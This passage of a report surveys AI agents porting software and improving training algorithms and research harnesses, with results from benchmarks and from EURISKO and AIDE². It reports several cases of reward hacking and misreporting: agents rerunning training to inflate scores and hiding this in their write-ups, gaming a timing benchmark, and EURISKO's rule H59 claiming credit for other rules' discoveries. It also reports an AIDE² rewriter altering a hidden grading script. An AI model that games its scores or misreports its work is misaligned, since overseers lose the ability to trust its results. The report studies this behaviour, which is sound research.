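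GitHub did something similar with the harness that runs the agents in Copilot, its coding assistant, and handles their sessions, tools and calls to the model. Stephen Toub (2026), an engineer at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, describes the work in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*. The agents rewrote the harness from TypeScript into more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Jovanović (2026) reports in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that this took about 14.5 weeks and that the new version ran 3 to 6 times faster in GitHub's benchmarks, or 6 to 21 times faster in a mode that users have to switch on.

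Sumner had replaced Bun all at once because he expected a gradual change to require a lot of temporary code. Toub's team replaced one component at a time in the live project. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 sets of changes, and the team kept releasing new versions throughout. Toub did most of the work while colleagues reviewed it and built the connections to other software. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports Toub's estimate that the rewrite cost about $120,000 in model use and took three weeks of one engineer's time, and that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

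In both cases, an AI system helped improve the code around itself, as forecasts of recursive self-improvement assume. But the agents made the kind of change that Yudkowsky placed at the lowest stage of a seed AI's understanding, where the same algorithm runs faster. A harness that starts sooner and uses less memory saves time and money, but it does not by itself make the model better at reasoning.

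### Tests as a substitute for understanding

Engineer's Codex gives a simple reason why agents do well at such work, which is that the existing program serves as the specification for the new one. If T is the set of inputs that the tests cover, the new program has to satisfy

new(x) = old(x) for every x in T

An agent can check that a ported program gives the same results as the old one without knowing why the old one gives them. For example, a library's lending program might stop increasing a fine after 40 days. An agent that ports the program has to copy that limit, and if it writes 30 by mistake, a test against the old program can catch the error, whether the limit comes from a law, a promise to students or somebody's guess. If the library then asks for a fairer system of fines, the agent can't use the old program to check what the right result would be, and whether it may change the limit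 depends on why the limit exists.

Naur thought the hardest part of changing a program was seeing which of its existing facilities a new demand resembled. A port involves no new demand, so this difficulty hardly arises. Copying also preserves code that nobody understands. A faithful port of OpenSSL would have kept line 247, whereas Roeckx broke the program when he tried to change it.

But tests can replace understanding only where they exist. Engineer's Codex warns that agents miss the hidden behaviour of old systems, and the limit on file names in Bun is a good example. The developer in METR's trial who wanted to keep a line of code to support older versions had the same worry.

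People also supplied a good deal of understanding in these projects. Sumner had written the original Bun and ported code between languages before. He decided to keep Bun's structure, read much of the new code next to the old, and corrected the agents' instructions when he saw what was going wrong. It was as if a member of group A had supervised the work on the compiler. Scott Chacon used agents to rewrite Git in Rust. He had hoped to define the job, run agents in loops and finish in a few days, but found that it didn't work that way.

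Older business software may be a harder test. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, Arie van Deursen discusses a Microsoft job advertisement whose goal was "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code." He calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a program of several million lines in months. Sumner's port of Bun has since reached that speed, adding about a million lines in 11 days. But Bun was five years old, had an unusually thorough set of tests and still had its original author. A bank whose original programmers are gone and whose programs have few tests would first have to find out what those programs do.

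Much of the work on large programs has goals that tests don't check. In the projects METR studied, a change also had to satisfy reviewers with high standards. Becker and colleagues mention early results in which agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on such tasks alone. The agents could often write the central part of a change correctly, but they typically left out important documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. Current agents are far better, and a team can write down many such requirements. It is harder to write down whether a feature should exist, or which design will make the next five changes easy. Changing a training algorithm is somewhere between such work and work that tests can fully check, because the agent has a score to raise but no older program that already gives the right answers.

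### How well AI-written changes last

The Bun team kept looking for faults after the port. By July, it had completed 11 rounds of security review with Claude and run the parts of Bun that read files and code on 100 billion automatically generated inputs, which led to about 15 further sets of changes. This work is thorough, but it covers only about two months, whereas Naur's compiler lost its structure over ten years as people added to it.

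Larger samples give some reason for concern. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but time spent reviewing changes, bugs per developer and incidents per set of changes had all grown several times faster than their output.

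Some of this would happen even if AI wrote code as well as people do, because developers who produce more code also produce more bugs. Incidents per set of changes are harder to explain this way, though each set may have become larger. The data also don't come from an experiment, so other changes at these companies could have contributed. The review should be read with some caution, because it says METR's second trial left the estimate for the original developers essentially unchanged, when it went from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speed-up.

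The Faros data also don't show whether the structure of the programs got worse. To find out, researchers would have to check a few years later how hard the programs are to change.

### What people still understand

In METR's first trial, 75% of the developers said they read every line of code the AI wrote. The 2026 rewrites went too fast for this to be practical. The agents that ported Bun wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute, and Jovanović notes that no human read all 800,000 lines of the new Copilot software. Sumner's and Toub's teams had to judge the code largely by its test results, other agents' reports and the parts that people did read.

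How much understanding people lose depends on how the agents do the work. Sumner says the new Bun feels very similar to the old one, because Claude translated it almost line by line and kept its architecture. Anyone who understood the Zig version can find their way around the Rust version, so people largely kept their theory of the program. That understanding would be more at risk if agents redesigned the program, or wrote a new one that no person had known well. Even a port can leave a program's owner unable to work on the code directly. The engineer Julien Danjou, for example, could not write Rust when he released a tool that had moved to it from Python.

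In an experiment published in early 2026, Anthropic tested how AI assistance affects learning. It gave 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz shortly afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%, and the assistant had not made people significantly faster. Those who asked it for explanations, or otherwise kept thinking about the problem, learned more than those who only had it write the code.

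The experiment was small and tested people using a library for the first time, so it can't show what happens to people like Sumner, who already know a program when they hand it over to agents. It is more relevant to the people who will replace them. The gap between the groups was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person would most need to supervise an agent's work.

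## Agents asked to improve the way a model learns

A better training algorithm benefits every model trained with it, perhaps including the successor of the agent that improved it. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), Chi, Li and colleagues argue that any compounding in recursive self-improvement must come mostly from better training algorithms. Agents can also write faster code or assemble better data, but hardware limits how fast code can run, and the supply of human text is finite.

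In August 2026, Chi and colleagues published a test of whether agents can improve the way a model learns. They gave agents the code of ten research projects and asked them to improve each project's training algorithm. More than half of the submissions that changed anything did not change how the model learns.

### Tuning a run and changing how a model learns

In the simplest training algorithm, each step changes a weight by the rule

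new weight = old weight − η × g

where g measures how fast the model's error grows as the weight increases, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. An agent that halves η or trains for twice as long has tuned the run, but the model still learns by the same rule. An agent that replaces g with an average of its recent values has changed the rule. The model also learns differently if the agent redefines the error, for example by counting mistakes on hard examples twice, because this changes g for every weight.

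The size of a code change doesn't show whether it affects how the model learns, since one new line can replace the learning rule. Chi and colleagues therefore had a language model read each submission and sort its changes into eight kinds. Four kinds only tune the run, by changing how long it lasts, settings such as the learning rate, which saved copy of the model to keep, or how many weights to train. The other four change how the model learns, by altering the definition of the error, the kind of feedback the model gets, the update rule or the training data.

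### Four hours to change the code

The ten projects work on small open models. One trains a language model to solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place, and another trains a model to forget certain information. Two don't involve any training. One averages the weights of 72 image-recognition models, and the other deletes 70% of a language model's weights while trying to harm its performance as little as possible.

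An agent has four hours on one GPU, the kind of chip that trains most neural networks. It can change almost anything in the code and run a quick test of its ideas any number of times. The researchers then take only the code, run it from a clean start for up to 12 hours, and score the resulting model with an evaluator the agent never had access to. They run and score the original code the same way for comparison.

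Because the projects measure success differently, Chi and colleagues convert every result to a common scale. A model that has learned nothing useful gets 0, the original algorithm gets 0.1, and a theoretically perfect result gets 1. For results better than the original's, the formula is

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (improvement over the original / largest possible improvement)

The project that deletes weights uses perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. The original code leaves the model with a perplexity of 53.4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. The formula uses logarithms of perplexity, since these correspond to the error that training reduces. The best submissions brought the perplexity down to 13.0:

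0.1 + 0.9 × (ln 53.4 − ln 13.0) / (ln 53.4 − ln 1) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.41 / 3.98 = 0.42

### What the agents achieved

Chi and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) and Kimi K3. They ran most of these models at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. The average score across the 290 attempts was 0.166. Opus 5 did best, averaging 0.250, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.191. In 124 attempts the result was worse than the original algorithm's, and 19 of these produced no usable model.

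Scores differed widely between projects. The mean was about 0.34 on Sokoban and 0.33 on the deletion of weights, but only about 0.12 across the other eight projects. In one of those eight, which trains a model to write code, the best attempt raised the success rate from 12.7% to 13.8%.

These low scores are partly a result of the scale. A perplexity of 1 would mean predicting every word of an article with certainty, which no model can do, even before 70% of its weights are removed. No people attempted the tasks, so we can't compare the best agent's score of 0.250 with a good researcher's. The comparison with the original code is easier to interpret, although many of the 124 failures were close to ties.

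The researchers could classify the changes in 263 submissions. Of these, 141 only tuned the run, and their mean score was 0.126. The other 122 changed how the model learns, and their mean score was 0.226. The gap is smaller without Sokoban, with means of 0.128 and 0.182. From the lowest level of effort to the highest, the share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% to 64%, and the mean score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

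Chi and colleagues infer that effort helps mainly by making agents more likely to attempt the changes that improve results. However, the agents chose whether to tune the run or change the learning, and the stronger models, which might have scored higher anyway, chose to change the learning more often. Effort also affected much else. Among the GPT-5.6 models, the median number of test runs rose from 4 to 16 between the lowest and highest effort levels, and the median number of edited lines rose from 18 to 246. But the average score of Opus 5, the best model, fell from between 0.27 and 0.29 at the three lower effort levels to 0.190 and 0.225 at the two highest, mainly because it no longer mastered Sokoban.

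### How the best submissions worked

The original Sokoban code uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries moves and gets a reward when it solves a puzzle. The submissions with perfect scores instead generated many puzzles, worked out the best move at every step and trained the model to copy those moves. This changes how the model learns, but it works only because an ordinary program can already solve the puzzles, so it would not help train a model to do something that no program or person can do yet. Improvements to training algorithms matter because later models also benefit from them, and later models would benefit very little from this one.

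In the deletion project, one agent added a stage that the original didn't have, in which the remaining weights learn to imitate the complete model. Its first attempt had failed badly, with a perplexity of 572. The agent found that one step of its code overwrote the input to the first layer, so a later step used activations from layer 31 to choose which of the first layer's weights to delete. Elana Simon's fault in PyTorch was similar but harder to notice, because it only made a model somewhat worse than it should have been.

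Another agent made its experiments faster before it tried to improve anything. Testing one way of mixing the 72 image models took about 190 seconds, and the agent built a tool that did it in 0.38 seconds. The agent could then compare five methods of choosing the mixture. The gain was small, as in all attempts at this project. The best raised accuracy from 68.6% to 70.1%.

All three agents had to understand a system in some depth, but that system was never the agent itself. They read the code, ran experiments and looked at activations, as a human researcher would, and the language models they worked on had 7 billion weights or fewer. A company can bring an agent closer to working on its own design by giving it a related model, as OpenAI did when it had GPT-5.6 Sol handle the post-training of the smaller Luna. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the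 smaller Luna model*, Sol found the training settings, selected the GPUs and ran the script, which is tuning and running rather than redesign.

### An attempt to match a published method

Four hours is a short time for research, and the research institute Epoch AI gave agents far more resources in a test called InnovationEval, which *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a new technique for post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Epoch compared their techniques with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper by human researchers, which neither agent had seen, and neither had internet access.

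Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But it made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of time, the part of Sol's method that complied with the task achieved 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method achieved none of SDPO's gain.

Both agents' write-ups made their work look better than it was. When their ideas didn't work, the agents repeated nearly identical training runs and used the best results. Scores vary by chance, so this makes a useless method look useful. If the scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level. Both agents recognised in their reasoning that the reruns would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints"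 (saved copies of a model). Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. The write-ups also gave detailed explanations of mechanisms that contributed little, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them.

When Claude gave a false account of how it adds, it had no access to the calculation. These agents had full records of their experiments, so their misleading explanations must have a different cause. Owen and Bye think the reruns were probably reward hacking, but can't tell how much was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, a person who wants to build on the work has to check every result and find out which part of the method mattered.

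SDPO is a demanding comparison for the agents in one respect, because it is a single method that worked well enough to be published. Researchers also have many ideas that fail, and a human team with the same task and budget might not have matched SDPO either.

This objection doesn't explain why the agents also struggled when they knew the answer. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch was finishing its report, and their training data probably included the paper. Astra got the highest score of any model, with a method based on a partial, uncredited copy of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. In a separate experiment, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts reached the original paper's score.

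So the agents could have a description of an improvement and still fail to get all of it working. Papers, like other documentation, leave out some of what their authors know, such as which early failures to ignore. Fable 5.1 may have lacked this kind of knowledge when it gave up.

### Two papers that agents could not have read

Agents also gave up on ideas too early in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues. Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public. One was about the personalities that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles its training data. An agent worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on model use and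 additional credit for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation, because the agent works on the same question as a real study without seeing that study.

Both agents were Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Their papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, which are clear rejections.

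The agents did the engineering without trouble. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable version. Most of the researchers' colleagues had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The agents' first ideas were also reasonable and resembled the researchers' early approaches.

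The agents' trouble began when they tested these ideas on small data sets that they had made up or picked by hand. They dropped an idea as soon as it failed. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The other rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it settled on a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed this paper, objected that a few failed attempts can't show that nothing would work.

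Other AI models reviewed the agents' drafts and raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. The agents' own reviewing system never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims instead of looking for a better approach. Both agents ended with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study were, however, more honest than those in InnovationEval. The study found no significant reward hacking, and the agents withdrew attractive claims when the evidence went against them. This may be because the agents in InnovationEval were asked for a higher score, which an agent can get by repeating a run, whereas a paper can count as finished even if it reports a negative result.

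Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues add that some members of their own team are known for doubting that recursive self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence, which could have influenced how they designed and interpreted the study. AI reviewers raised similar objections, which is some reassurance, but nobody knows whether they would have accepted a good paper. When the researchers repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, they saw most of the same weaknesses. This agent found better data, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

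They could not test Fable 5, because Anthropic has deliberately limited what the model will do in frontier AI research. If the same limits applied in InnovationEval, they may explain some of Fable 5's poor result there.

Whether poor judgement of this kind would hold back AI progress depends on how much of the progress requires open-ended research. Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the researchers, discuss this in the essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) with the help of Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest as it is, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

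1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If half of the work becomes a hundred times faster, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.5 + 0.005), or about 2. They acknowledge that it is still unclear how far companies could get by working only on tasks with a clear score, which agents do much better.

### Records in training speed

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and programmers compete to train a network on it to 94% accuracy in the shortest time. The record on one A100 GPU was 1.98 seconds when researchers gave three models five attempts each to improve on it. Fable 5 reduced the time to 1.83 seconds, an improvement of 7.6%. It trained the network first on images shrunk from 32 pixels wide to 24, then on slightly larger ones, and on full-size images only towards the end. The time saved on the early steps more than made up for the few extra steps the network needed.

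Training on smaller images goes beyond tuning, because it changes what the network learns from. People had long used the technique on larger images, but it doesn't appear in the published solutions for CIFAR-10. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat the record. When the researchers gave them an older and slower program, the models improved it mostly by shortening the training and adjusting settings. Both also thought of using smaller images, but neither tried it. In one run, Opus 4.8 passed over the idea because it wrongly believed that the fastest existing programs already did something similar.

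During the attempts, the researchers' scoring software had measured an improvement of 22%. Part of this came from tricks such as doing some of the work before the clock started, resubmitting the program hoping to get a faster machine, and pausing for a minute beforehand to let the GPU cool down. The researchers had to remove the tricks and run the program 200 times to find the real gain.

Agents have also made a small language model learn in fewer steps. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models, lasting up to eight days each on eight GPUs. The agents had to get a model with 124 million weights to a target error in as few training steps as possible. They could change the optimizer, which is the part of the code that applies the update rule, but not the model's architecture. Fable 5 got the number down to 2,726. According to Plushcap's *Measuring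 Autonomous AI Research*, a summary of the experiment, the starting point was 3,290 steps and the record claimed by a human was 2,600, so Fable 5 closed most of the gap:

(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 81.7%

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists Opus 5 at 2,920 steps and GPT-5.6 Sol at 3,042. The leading models generally reached these results with techniques that people had already invented. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) reported that in an earlier round, Opus 4.7 was briefly ahead of people, needing 2,930 steps against a human baseline of 2,990. Opus 4.7 and a GPT-5.5 agent made about 10,000 training runs between them.

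Fast trials probably explain much of the contrast with InnovationEval. An agent that can test an idea on CIFAR-10 in two seconds doesn't need good judgement about which ideas to test. In InnovationEval, each trial used a noticeable part of the budget and produced a noisy result, so the agent had to decide which disappointing results to believe.

### Results with newer models

Models released since the summer do better. Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SINGULARITY-BENCH*, gave agents six jobs in AI development and compared the results with systems that people had built, on the same hardware. Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat the human-built system in all six. Three of the jobs involved training a model, with a limit of 12 hours on four GPUs:

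| Job | Human-built reference | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a language model from scratch (perplexity, lower is better) | 14.17 | 12.77 | 13.33 | 12.89 |
| Prepare a model for later reinforcement learning (accuracy after it) | 17.5% | 31.9% | 17.8% | 20.1% |
| Train a coding agent by reinforcement learning (tasks solved) | 53.9% | 53.3% | 53.0% | 51.7% |

Opus 5 also beat the reference in the first two jobs, although it averaged 0.250 in AI4AI-Bench. These results are consistent because a result can be far from a theoretical optimum and still be better than what people have built.

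In the first job, Opus 5.5 used about half as much computation as the reference. It measured how fast the hardware could train and chose a smaller model to suit that speed. It also replaced the reference's update rule, AdamW, with a newer one called Muon, and lowered the learning rate gradually over the last 40% of the run. These changes include both tuning and a different way of learning, and all use known methods. The reference followed a published recipe less closely fitted to a 12-hour run, which left the agents room to improve on it.

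Some of Opus 5.5's large gain in the second job came from a better fit to the tests. The later reinforcement learning mostly taught models to give their answers in the right format, so the result depended heavily on how well the model could already answer. Opus 5.5 trained its model on complete worked solutions with checked answers, set out as the tests would require, while more than half of the reference's training text was ordinary web pages and code. In the third job, no agent beat the reference.

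The other three jobs were to serve a large model to users, build a coding harness and distribute 28 models over 16 GPUs. These are closer to ordinary engineering, where newer models have also become more useful to people. In METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants tried to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to make the same progress that those using the older Opus 4.6 made in eight.

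Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are smaller than real recursive self-improvement would require. Opus 5.5 could begin its main training run after 44 minutes of preparation, and anyone who doubts one of its choices can repeat the run in half a day. A developer can't easily repeat a run that takes months, and has to predict from small experiments what will happen in a large one. Such predictions are sometimes right, as with Muon, an early entry in the contest to train a small language model quickly, which developers have since used for models as large as Kimi K2.

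## Programs that rewrite their own code: EURISKO and AIDE²

The agents in AI4AI-Bench changed the training code of other models. Around 1980, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, built EURISKO, a program that could read and change its own rules. In September 2026, the company Weco AI published AIDE², a system that similarly changes the harness of a research agent. Both systems tried many changes, measured the results and kept what scored well, which did not require knowing why a change worked.

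### Why small changes to the code made sense

EURISKO grew out of AM, an earlier program of Lenat's that explored elementary mathematics. AM made new ideas by changing the short pieces of code that defined old ones. The code was in Lisp, a programming language that John McCarthy had based on the foundations of mathematics. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, gives the definition of a set of sets as an example. In English, it is:

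s is a set, and every element of s is a set.

AM could replace "set" with "list" and get the definition of a list of lists, which is also a sensible mathematical idea. It then looked for examples of the new idea and patterns among them.

Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), attribute the frequent success of such blind edits mostly to representation, the form in which a program stores its ideas. Many useful mathematical ideas take only a line or two of Lisp, so an edit to one of them often produces another. As AM built new ideas from earlier ones, its definitions grew to half a page, and edits to these rarely gave anything useful. Similarly, changing one word of "boil the egg" may well produce another sensible instruction, such as "fry the egg", but a random one-word change to a page of tax law will probably just make the law wrong.

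Lenat also wanted EURISKO to discover new heuristics, or rules of thumb about where to look for ideas. One heuristic was that if an operation has often succeeded, it is worth trying to generalise. At first, each rule consisted of an "if" part and a "then" part, and many of these parts were more than a page long. When the program edited them, the new rules were almost always useless or harmful.

Over six years, Lenat split the rules into small labelled parts, called slots. One slot held a quick test of whether the rule might be relevant, another held the conjectures it should make, and another held what it should print at the end. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and edits began to produce useful rules again. The labels also helped, because EURISKO could use them to predict what kind of code each slot would hold and roughly how long it should take to run. EURISKO also added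 its own slots, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

EURISKO could learn from bad edits. It once replaced "and" with "or" in the part of a rule that tested whether the rule might be relevant. The new rule passed this test much more often, but was actually relevant no more often than the old one. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. It tried each in turn and kept one against replacing "and" with "or" in a rule's conditions, along with a version of another.

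EURISKO therefore had a description of itself that it could edit productively, but Lenat had done most of the work of finding the right form for it. The program got stuck where that form didn't fit. It could change the code that controlled its main loop, but its changes always caused bugs. Lenat attributes this partly to the program's poor grasp of programming and of how learning works. In mathematics, EURISKO found 200 interesting concepts in about 500 hours, but no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggests that people had already explored these fields too thoroughly, or that he had organised the mathematics too rigidly.

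This explanation fits the cases, but Lenat drew it from those same cases, and he admits that the argument is circular. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, praised him for trying to explain AM's problems, since researchers usually abandoned such projects after a few successful examples. But Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, wrote the same year that AM was a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. Such studies have recently become easier. According to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, enthusiasts found the code in a Stanford archive after Lenat's death, and one of them got EURISKO running with almost no changes.

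### A rule that took credit for others' discoveries

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a fixed budget. The program changed its fleet, simulated a battle against earlier designs, and turned the lessons into new design rules. Each battle took between 2 and 30 minutes. After about 1,300 hours of computing, it had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Nearly all its opponents in the 1981 national tournament entered fleets of about 20 large ships. EURISKO won, and it won again in 1982 with a new fleet after the organisers changed the rules.

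Lenat later told the writer George Johnson that he had never played the game by hand. But he had looked through the program's work every morning, deleting rules he thought were wrong and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the victory and EURISKO about 40%.

The winning designs depended on loopholes in the game, as Lenat acknowledged. For example, when an enemy hit a ship, its crew fell to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. This tactic worked because of the game's rules and would be no use to a real navy.

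The same kind of search also found a loophole in EURISKO's own scoring. Each rule had a worth of up to about 1,000, which was meant to reflect how useful it had been. H59, one of the first rules EURISKO created, quickly reached 999. Lenat watched it and found that whenever the program made a promising new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the conjecture's list of discoverers. This is reward hacking, and it required no intention to cheat. Lenat had difficulty preventing it because EURISKO's rules could change any safeguard he added to the code. He eventually put a small amount of code where the rest of the program couldn't modify it.

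Another new rule was that all rules made by the program were terrible and EURISKO should delete them. This rule was one of the first that EURISKO deleted, which solved the problem.

### How AIDE² works

Unlike EURISKO, a current language model has learned from a vast amount of code what programs are usually for, so it can make sensible changes to ordinary code without Lenat's slots. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, used this to improve a research agent. The agent receives a working program and a score to raise, and tries one change after another. Its harness decides which attempt to build on, what information to give the model and which attempt to submit at the end. AIDE² changes this harness in a loop:

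1. Weco's software grades a simple starting agent, AIDE₀.
2. Another agent, the rewriter, reads the earlier versions and their grades, and proposes a change to the code of the best one.
3. The new version works on a fixed set of tasks, with a fixed amount of money to spend on each. It sees a score for every solution it tries, and finally submits one solution per task.
4. The software scores these solutions on data that the new version has never seen, and averages the scores to get the version's grade.
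5. If the grade is higher than the best so far, the new version becomes the one to beat. Otherwise the old one stays.
6. The loop returns to step 2.

If r₁ to r_T are the hidden scores on the T tasks, the grade of agent a is

g(a) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

The tasks involve training models, solving puzzles like those in programming contests, and improving other agents' harnesses. The fixed budget keeps a version from getting a better grade simply by using more resources. The hidden data make it harder to raise the grade by exploiting the visible score. This evidently mattered, because across three runs, about a quarter of the rejected versions that received a grade had beaten the best version on the visible scores.

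But the tests were hidden only from the agent being tested. The rewriter received every grade, so over many rounds it could fit the harness to these particular tasks. Srikanth and colleagues therefore also tested the resulting harnesses on benchmarks that were not used in the run.

### What eight days of rewriting achieved

In the main run, the rewriter made 99 proposals in eight days, and the loop accepted seven. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for Weco's own research agent, which its engineers had developed over two years. In two further runs, the loop accepted two and four proposals.

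An accepted change raised the grade by 0.011 on average. Srikanth and colleagues regard differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs, so one or two of the seven may have been lucky. The final grade is also the highest of about a hundred noisy measurements, which probably makes it somewhat too high. The separate benchmarks don't have this problem. They show the starting agent, the versions from steps 47 and 85, and the human-engineered agent as follows:

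| Test | AIDE₀ | Version 47 | Version 85 | Human-engineered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench: programming contests (score) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench: machine-learning contests (percentile, from 0 to 1) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench: research code (improvement) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2: a weather model (gain in skill) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
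| KernelBench: reward hacking (lower is better) | 55% | 39% | 32% | 39% |

Version 85 is clearly better than AIDE₀. It leads the human-engineered agent by a large margin in the programming contests, but the two are nearly tied on FML-Bench. The weather result is striking because the loop had never used a task of that kind, though that result comes from only one task with three attempts per agent.

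The gains may also be smaller with stronger models. All the grading used Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap model from Google. In the programming contests, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with the new harness, beating Claude Fable 5, which scored 1,796 with the old one. But on MLE-Bench, Fable 5 did about equally well with either harness.

To measure reward hacking, Srikanth and colleagues had the agents speed up kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. The agents saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then used the kernels to train real models. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel had seemed more than 2% faster by itself but then crashed or lost more than half of that gain. With only 38 cases, the fall from 55% to 32% means about 21 reward hacks for AIDE₀ and 12 for version 85. The human-engineered agent had about 15, which is not very different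 from 12. A kernel can also fail in a real program without any cheating, so the measure may include some honest mistakes.

Nothing in the loop rewarded this improvement directly. One possible cause is a reminder that version 85 adds whenever it asks the model for code, saying that the score will depend on hidden data. Srikanth and colleagues can't say which changes were responsible.

### What changed in the code

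AIDE₀ always built on its highest-scoring solution, so it could spend a whole budget polishing one mediocre idea. Version 85 has five strategies, such as cautious changes and aggressive rewrites, and usually chooses between them with a standard formula called UCB1:

priority of strategy i = average score of i + √(2 × ln n / nᵢ)

where n is the number of choices so far and nᵢ is how often the agent has chosen strategy i. After 100 choices, a strategy that the agent has used 50 times gets a bonus of 0.43, and one that it has used five times gets 1.36. A neglected strategy therefore gets another chance even if its early results were poor. In every fifth step, version 85 also takes the best solution so far and continues it with a different strategy.

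The other large change was to replace the full record of earlier attempts with a short summary. AIDE₀ included every earlier attempt in its prompts, and the prompts grew until some runs exceeded the model's context window and stopped. With the summary, Version 85's prompts were about one-fiftieth as long by the end of a run on two of the benchmarks, which leaves more money for further attempts.

Some of the code that the loop kept has no effect. One rule was supposed to stop the agent from submitting a solution that had scored well by luck, but it lowers every candidate's score in a way that never changes their order. When the researchers replayed it on the test runs, it hadn't changed any choices. The loop presumably accepted the rule because it came with a useful change or because that version of the agent scored well by chance. Srikanth and colleagues write that the finished agents are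 hard to interpret and that it is unclear which parts make them better.

Version 85 also repairs the hidden scoring script for one task, which had abandoned all of its test cases if any one of them failed. The researchers point out that the system repaired the fault rather than exploiting it. But the repair probably raised the grade, and it shows that the rewriter could affect how its own work was graded, as H59 could. The separate benchmarks don't use this script, so the repair can't explain the gains there.

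### What "self" means in AIDE²

AIDE² changed readable harness code, not any model's weights. The rewriter used Claude Opus 4.7, and the agent under test used Gemini 3 Flash. The rewriter's harness was the human-engineered agent, which stayed the same for all 99 proposals. So unlike a seed AI, the improved agent didn't design its successor, because a separate, unchanging agent wrote the changes.

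Srikanth and colleagues call the loop recursive self-improvement because each accepted version is the starting point for the next. Good's argument also requires the machine to become better at designing machines. To test whether this had happened, the researchers used version 47 as the rewriter in three runs of 50 steps and the human-engineered agent in three others, all starting from the same code. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. Version 47 seemed to reach that level sooner, after about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied too much for the researchers to conclude that it was better.

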